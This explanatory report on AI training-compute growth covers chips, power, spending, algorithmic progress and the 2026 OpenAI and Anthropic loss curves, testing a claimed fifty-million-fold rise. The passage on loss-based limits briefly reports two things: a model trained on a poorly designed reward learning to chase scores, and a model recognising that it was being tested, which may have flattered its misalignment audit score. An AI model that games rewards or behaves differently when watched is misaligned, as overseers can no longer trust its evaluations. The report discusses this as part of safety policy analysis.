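| Utilization | 33% | 33% | 1 |

The product is about 257,000. Speed per chip rose far faster than Epoch AI's trend, partly because the first speed is for 32-bit numbers and the second for 16-bit numbers.

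The growth in the number of chips is much more unusual. At the usual growth rate of 1.69-fold a year, OpenAI would have used about 12 times as many chips for GPT-4 as for GPT-1. It used 3,125 times as many, so moving from eight chips to a whole cluster, which a laboratory can do only once, contributed an extra factor of about 250. Without that extra factor, compute would have risen about 1,000-fold, or 4.2-fold a year, which is almost exactly the trend for the largest runs.

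One way to set a ceiling on the growth factor for the five years to the end of 2026 is to multiply the top values of the measured ranges for annual growth. These are 1.91 for the number of chips, 1.71 for run length, 1.2 for utilization and, from Pilz and colleagues, 1.7 for 16-bit speed per chip. Compute would then grow 6.7-fold a year, or 13,000-fold in five years. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double that to 26,000-fold.

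A second way is to estimate the largest run that existing hardware could support. If a company used all of Colossus 2 for nine months with 8-bit arithmetic and 56.5% utilization, the highest reported value in the table of published runs, it would perform about 4 × 10²⁸ operations. This is a generous upper limit, because Colossus 2 reached its present size too recently for anyone to have finished such a run by the end of 2026.

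| Starting run in 2021 | Final run | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan, 10²⁴ FLOP | Every part grows at the top of its range | 26,000 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | All of Colossus 2 for nine months | 40,000 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | All the world's AI chips for nine months | 1.3 million |
| Eight A100 chips for a month, 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | All of Colossus 2 for nine months | 19 million |

The increase in the second row is 13 times what fivefold yearly growth would produce. This is plausible for a ceiling, because Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. A company willing to stop its other work could therefore have jumped well above the trend, though again only once.

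In the last row, the growth factor is large mostly because the starting run is tiny. Hardware would allow a fifty-million-fold rise in five years if the first run used less than about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The largest runs of 2021 used over a thousand times that much.

### Forecasts for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible in 2030. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated their trends to June 2030 and projected that a leading system would have two million chips, a 16-bit speed of 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, a hardware cost of $200 billion and a power requirement of 9 gigawatts. Running that system for nine months at 40% utilization would provide 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure.

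Getting there from Astra by the end of 2030 would take about 3.4-fold growth a year, less than the recent trend. So far, data centers have grown faster than Pilz and colleagues' extrapolation. The right-hand column uses Epoch AI's list of sites and its newer figure for Colossus 2.

| Date | Extrapolated capacity (H100-equivalents) | Largest known or planned site |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 500,000 | 760,000 in May 2026 |
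| June 2027 | 1 million | 1.5 million by November 2026 |
| June 2028 | 3 million | 3.7 million planned for January 2028 |

The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold growth a year. Known plans imply slower growth. At the old rate the record would reach 6 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, but the largest site expected by then is Meta's Hyperion at 3.7 million. Larger sites may be missing, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its site data covers 44% of the world's AI compute.

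A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so companies would have to start now to have new sites of that size ready by the end of 2028. They can sometimes build faster. xAI reportedly built the first Colossus in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years.

Pilz and colleagues expected power to become the main constraint. In early 2025 they knew of no data center campus above one gigawatt, and the largest are only now reaching that size. A 9-gigawatt site would need the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and no industrial facility uses that much. A company could instead divide a training run among several sites, as Google reportedly did with Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. Total power supply is less of a problem in the United States, where Epoch AI expects AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027.

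Chip supply has tightened too. AI chips need processor dies from the most advanced factories, high-bandwidth memory, and a form of packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI found that in 2025 four chip designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging, but only about 12% of the advanced dies. AI companies can still get more dies by outbidding phone makers, but they have almost no other buyers to outbid for memory and packaging, so further growth requires new factories. Epoch AI considers memory perhaps the tightest constraint as of late 2025.

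Spending may be the hardest part to sustain. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more computation each year. Multiplying the two (1.70 × 1.49) gives about 2.5-fold growth a year, which matches the growth in chip sales since 2024. If spending stopped rising, the computing power sold would grow only about 1.5-fold a year.

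The largest laboratories have been able to grow faster than this because they started with a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples, a 20% share grows to about 80% by the end of 2030. If the world's total grows only 2.6-fold a year, they would need all of it by late 2029.

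After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry did. If chips keep improving at the current rate, spending would have to rise 2.7-fold a year. AI investment could be around $1 trillion in 2027, and at that growth rate it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of current world output. Epoch AI thinks growth like this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

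Several facts suggest growth will continue for the next few years. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so it can afford to rent more chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of Google's TPU chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters. Epoch AI sees some evidence that chip sales are slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the slowdown may only be a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Overall, Epoch AI says the main trends appear set to continue through 2030.

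However, more chips in total need not mean larger training runs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, which gives companies a reason to use new chips to serve customers. Kaplan also argues that a developer could stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Short delays matter much less. For example, Anthropic's six-week delay of a pretraining run is equivalent to a factor of only 1.2 in compute at fivefold yearly growth.

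Projections for 2030 therefore vary widely. If training compute grew from Astra's level only as fast as chip sales, the largest run at the end of that year would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Fourfold annual growth would bring it to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and fivefold growth to about 10³⁰. The last figure is five times Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of what would be feasible, but a fiftieth of the 5 × 10³¹ FLOP that the five-year claim implies for 2026.

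## Counting better algorithms as extra compute

Limits on chips, power and money rule out a fifty-million-fold rise between 2021 and 2026 in the operations used for the largest training runs. Effective compute can rise faster because it also counts the gain from better methods. It equals A × C, where C is the number of operations and A is that gain, measured from a base year.

At Epoch AI's trend of fivefold growth a year, physical training compute (C) rises 3,125-fold in five years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same arithmetic to project a roughly 3,000-fold rise by 2030. For effective compute to rise fifty-million-fold in five years, algorithmic efficiency (A) would also have to rise 16,000-fold, or 6.9-fold a year.

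### How researchers measure better methods

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a level of performance and record how much compute successive methods need to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) did this for image recognition. Matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. The paper also cites a 2013 review by Grace of fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation, where better algorithms had typically contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. Grace thought such figures were probably optimistic, partly because progress tends to be faster on problems with good measures.

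The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who collected more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a version of Chinchilla's law in which parameters and tokens are worth more in later models:

N_eff = N × e^(*at*), D_eff = D × e^(*bt*),

where *t* is the number of years since the base year and the fit supplies *a* and *b*. Effective compute is then C × e^((*a*+*b*)*t*), and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(*a* + *b*) years. Ho and colleagues found a halving time of about eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) restates this as 2.83-fold a year and 22,000-fold in total. The interval is wide partly because later models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard for a fit to separate the effect of date from that of size.

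Retraining models with old methods avoids that problem. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The models learned from different text, so their losses were not comparable. Patel and Han instead compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, which made the results noisier. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

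"Algorithmic progress" in this broad sense therefore includes better training text, which accounted for most of the gain in this experiment. Developers often use other models to filter or rewrite that text, and C excludes the compute this takes.

Progress looks much faster in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup. Over about two years, the speedup averages 5.7-fold a year. But the contest measures time, so better use of the chips counts as progress even if the number of operations stays the same. Contestants can also tune everything to one small model, and their gains may not carry over to a large one.

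Benchmark scores offer another route. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common scale of capability and treats each model's position as

capability = *k* × ln C + *b*.

Comparing models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute gives *k*. *b* is the capability that compute does not explain, so its yearly rise measures the improvement in methods. The paper finds that better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year. According to Epoch AI, record-setting models have improved by about 0.6 units a year on the same scale, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

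If better methods account for half of the improvement, they must have had the same effect as the growth in compute. So if the compute used by the best models rose fivefold a year, better methods were equivalent to another fivefold rise each year. But most of the best models of 2023 to 2025 used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, so the true yearly factor for that period was probably much lower.

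### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates assume that A depends only on the date, so that a method from 2023 saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by removing innovations one at a time from small models. The innovations it tested accounted for a gain of less than 10-fold. Others described in the literature added less than another 10-fold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

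The missing gain came mainly from methods that save more compute as training runs get larger. In scaling experiments, transformers had a better scaling exponent than LSTMs, the type of network they replaced. By including such differences, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* could account for a 6,930-fold gain, about a third of the original estimate.

A better exponent has this effect because the gap between the two methods widens with compute. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−α) with the old method and as C^(−β) with the new one, where β is larger. The compute that the old method would need to match the new one grows as C^(β/α), so the measured gain grows as

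C^(β/α − 1).

With exponents of 0.15 and 0.18, for example, the gain grows as C^0.2. If compute rises 3,125-fold, the gain from the new method increases fivefold, even if no one invents anything in the meantime. A study that compares models by date would count this increase as five years of algorithmic progress, although the extra compute caused it.

The result also depends on which old method is the reference. A large modern model has an enormous advantage over an LSTM but a much smaller one over an early transformer. Defining effective compute therefore requires a base method and a scale as well as a base year, and published multiples seldom give them.

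*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual estimate of A to economists' productivity residual, the growth that measured inputs don't explain. It considers the evidence for scale-dependent gains conclusive and calls the simple product A × C misspecified. In its extreme alternative, better methods improve capability only if a developer has enough training compute to exploit them. AI systems doing research could then produce much better algorithms without an equally large jump in capability until training compute caught up.

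### The sum for five years

Multiplying fivefold annual growth in compute by threefold annual growth from better methods gives 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, or about 760,000-fold growth in five years. At that rate, effective compute would take six and a half years to grow fifty-million-fold. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates.

| Estimate of better methods | Gain per year | Gain over five years | Effective compute over five years |
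|---|---|---|---|
| Innovations that help at every scale, 2012–2023 | at most 1.5 | 8 | 25,000 |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end of the interval | 1.8 | 20 | 61,000 |
| Retrained recipes and text, 2019–2025 | 1.9 | 24 | 74,000 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8 | 180 | 570,000 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end of the interval | 5.3 | 4,100 | 13 million |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 5.7 | 6,300 | 20 million |
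| Needed for fifty million | 6.9 | 16,000 | 50 million |

None of these estimates reaches 6.9-fold a year. If compute also grew sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's interval, the speedrun's rate would give a combined increase of 49-million-fold, close to the claimed fifty million. But this calculation applies a small model's rate to the largest runs, over more than twice the period covered by the contest's record.

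Bhatia's fifty-million-fold rise can't be a rise in effective compute either. If better methods tripled effective compute each year, they would multiply it by a further 8,600 over the eight and a quarter years from GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra, making the total rise more than 400-billion-fold.

The laboratories may have seen faster progress than these estimates show. In an investor video before Anthropic's stock market listing, co-founder Tom Brown explained that a compute multiplier of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the compute, and that multipliers accumulate. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026) describes a slide that plots this multiplier for code from July 2024 to October 2026. The line rises on a logarithmic axis with no numbers, and the points are approximate and illustrative, according to a footnote.

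Jacob Coxon, who says the slide was a major reason for resigning from Anthropic, reads the curve as faster-than-exponential progress. Omar Khattab of MIT thinks the footnote makes the curve meaningless, while Thariq, a former Anthropic employee, considers the footnote routine legal language. The axis has no numbers, so neither side can calculate a yearly growth factor from the slope. Infobae also notes that Anthropic reported a more than fourfold rise in "compute efficiency" between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. People could easily mistake this figure for such a growth factor, but it measures revenue per unit of compute.

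METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Reinforcement learning and the world's chips

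Compute for reinforcement learning has grown faster than compute for pretraining because it started so low. Epoch AI cites tenfold growth every four months for post-training, and at that rate reinforcement learning compute would rise fifty-million-fold in about two years and seven months. Once reinforcement learning accounts for a large part of total compute, though, its compute can grow only about as fast as the total.

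Some developers have apparently reached that point. According to a comment in *tdko's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, xAI used similar amounts of compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning on Grok 4.

The largest multiple for reinforcement learning comes from comparing the start and end of the period. Measured from 10²² FLOP, which is one percent of ERNIE 3.0 Titan's compute, the rise since late 2021 is about 48,000-fold if half of Astra's estimated total went to reinforcement learning, and only 95,000-fold if all of it did. A fifty-million-fold rise to half of Astra's total would have to start from about 10¹⁹ FLOP. A small experiment in 2021 could easily have used that little, but the multiple would then depend more on the choice of experiment than on the growth of the field.

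Reinforcement learning also counts as a better method. Epoch AI attributes a roughly tenfold saving in compute to the new post-training methods of 2024. Counting that as a separate, one-time gain raises the five-year total from 760,000-fold to 7.6 million-fold. Estimates based on benchmark scores may already include part of this saving, though those based on pretraining loss do not.

The total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown far too slowly to explain the claim. At 3.3-fold a year, the higher of Epoch AI's two rates, it rises 390-fold in five years. The world had perhaps 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, so a fifty-million-fold rise would mean it had the equivalent of one H100 at the end of 2021.

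### The loss curves of late 2026

Pretraining loss should show the combined effect of more compute and better methods, but the leading laboratories kept their losses secret until November 2026. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Kaplan replied on 4 December with the losses of Anthropic's models. The table gives the main points, and most of its figures come from 机器之心.

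| Laboratory | Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| OpenAI | unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
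| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 |
| Anthropic | unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, citing Kaplan's essay, that each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's lower numbers therefore do not mean that its models are better. OpenAI tests its models on code from its own internal codebase. Their perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, so even GPT-3.5's predictions were on average only as uncertain as a choice among fewer than three equally likely tokens. The losses for web text in Chinchilla's law are much higher because web text is less predictable than code.

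The unit matters because loss per token depends on how much text a token contains. Suleyman has suggested that laboratories report bits per byte, which is the loss per token divided by ln 2 and by the average number of bytes per token. At four bytes per token, OpenAI's loss of 0.761 per token would be 0.27 bits per byte.

Two companies can compare their models directly when they use the same test and tokenizer. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on the same code and got 0.819, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. Suleyman said this was in the same range as the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

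### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

OpenAI's curve bends sharply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the acceleration as roughly 4 to 10 times.

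Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. He concludes that the company's progress over those nearly three years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models.

Benchmark scores sped up at a different time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was hardly changing then. According to 机器之心's account of the METR analysis, the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, but the index did not speed up to the same degree.

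OpenAI attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027. Earlier models showed little sign of this in the NanoGPT speedrun. The Decoder reports that, starting from a highly optimized record and with a budget of up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

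gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, fills in a similar explanation from public information. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research continued and its chips accumulated. Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply the saved-up ideas and spare compute in a few quick steps. gw does not claim that this is certainly right, but considers it the default explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out. If it is correct, part of the steep slope is catching up and will not last, much like the early growth in compute from GPT-1 to GPT-3.

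The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that the amount of test data is small. He also raises the possibility that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. If each new token held 3% more text, the loss per token would rise by about 3% even if the model predicted the text equally well. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then equal 0.878 on the old scale, and the flat period would look less flat. This correction would reduce the sevenfold ratio, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

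Using code as test data could also introduce error. If recent OpenAI models wrote some of the test code, closely related models would probably predict it unusually well, and the curve would exaggerate their progress.

Anthropic's data only partly support a general acceleration. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as much steeper in 2026, but the listed losses of released models fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and only about one and a half times as fast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2. The losses of Anthropic's unreleased models fell from 0.238 in August 2026 to 0.225 in November, about three times the early rate, but three months of data are weak evidence.

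The strongest evidence that the fall in OpenAI's loss reflects a real improvement is what its models can now do. Pachocki reports that they began producing groundbreaking mathematical results after OpenAI upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Mowshowitz accepts this account but points out that many other things were improving at the same time, so it doesn't show that the lower loss caused the improvement.

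### Whether loss should set a limit

OpenAI published its curve to support a proposal that laboratories agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only after reaching a specified safety milestone. Pachocki argues that loss has tracked general ability through every generation of models, while benchmarks become too easy and have to be replaced. New capabilities should appear as loss falls to around 0.68–0.70, though Pachocki does not know what they will be.

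Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor limit on its own, mainly because it does not reflect the effect of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped it first, even though it scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index and o3 scored 149. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

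A developer could also easily make the measured loss worse. Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 summarizes them, include changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training, adding other training goals and training on text in a slightly different format from the test. None of these changes has to harm the finished product. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores.

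Kaplan supports this last objection with preliminary evidence from four Claude models that went through post-training together. Automated audits gave the smallest, Haiku 5.5, a misalignment score of 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, a score of 2.67 (lower is better). But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, which could have improved its score. Kaplan would combine loss with capability benchmarks, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and independent evaluators working inside the laboratories.

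### Why a loss curve does not give a compute factor

Anthropic's compute totals give some support to Kaplan's claim that algorithms now drive most of the growth in capability. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or under about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so some of them may have achieved much lower losses with little or no extra compute. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had said which models stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP, since the ones with the lowest losses could have used more.

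Dividing OpenAI's improvement between compute and methods is harder. If the reducible loss falls as C^(−γ), a drop from L₁ to L₂ is worth

((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/γ)

times as much effective compute. L₁ and L₂ are now public, but OpenAI does not know E, the floor that no model can go below. The corrected Chinchilla value of 1.82 is for web text and is higher than every loss on OpenAI's curve.

The next table illustrates how much the answer depends on the floor, but it is not an estimate. It uses an assumed exponent of 0.15, close to the value in DeepMind's original fit, and measures compute in terms of the methods behind GPT-3.5.

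| Assumed floor | GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 70-fold | about 150-fold |
| 0.6 | about 360-fold | about 1,400-fold |
| 0.68 | about 7,700-fold | about 150,000-fold |
| 0.7 | about 30,000-fold | about 2.4 million-fold |

GPT-6 Astra used about 370 times as many operations as GPT-3.5, according to published estimates. If GPT-6.2 Astra used a similar number, a floor of 0.6 would mean that better methods contributed nothing. A floor of 0.7 would make their contribution equivalent to almost 90 times as much compute, and a floor of 0.5 would mean that methods had become several times worse since 2022. The same two losses are therefore consistent with any view of how much algorithms have contributed.

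GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra are a little under five years apart, so comparing them is a useful test of the claim. With an exponent of 0.15, a fifty-million-fold rise in effective compute between them would require a loss floor of 0.744, which is impossible because OpenAI's unreleased model has already reached a loss of 0.732. If the same rise is instead measured from GPT-3.5 to the unreleased model, the floor would have to be 0.713, which conflicts with Pachocki's expectation that losses will reach 0.68 to 0.70.

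These results hold only for that exponent. With an exponent of 0.10 and a floor of 0.68, the fall in loss from GPT-3.5 to the unreleased model would correspond to a roughly 57-million-fold increase in compute.
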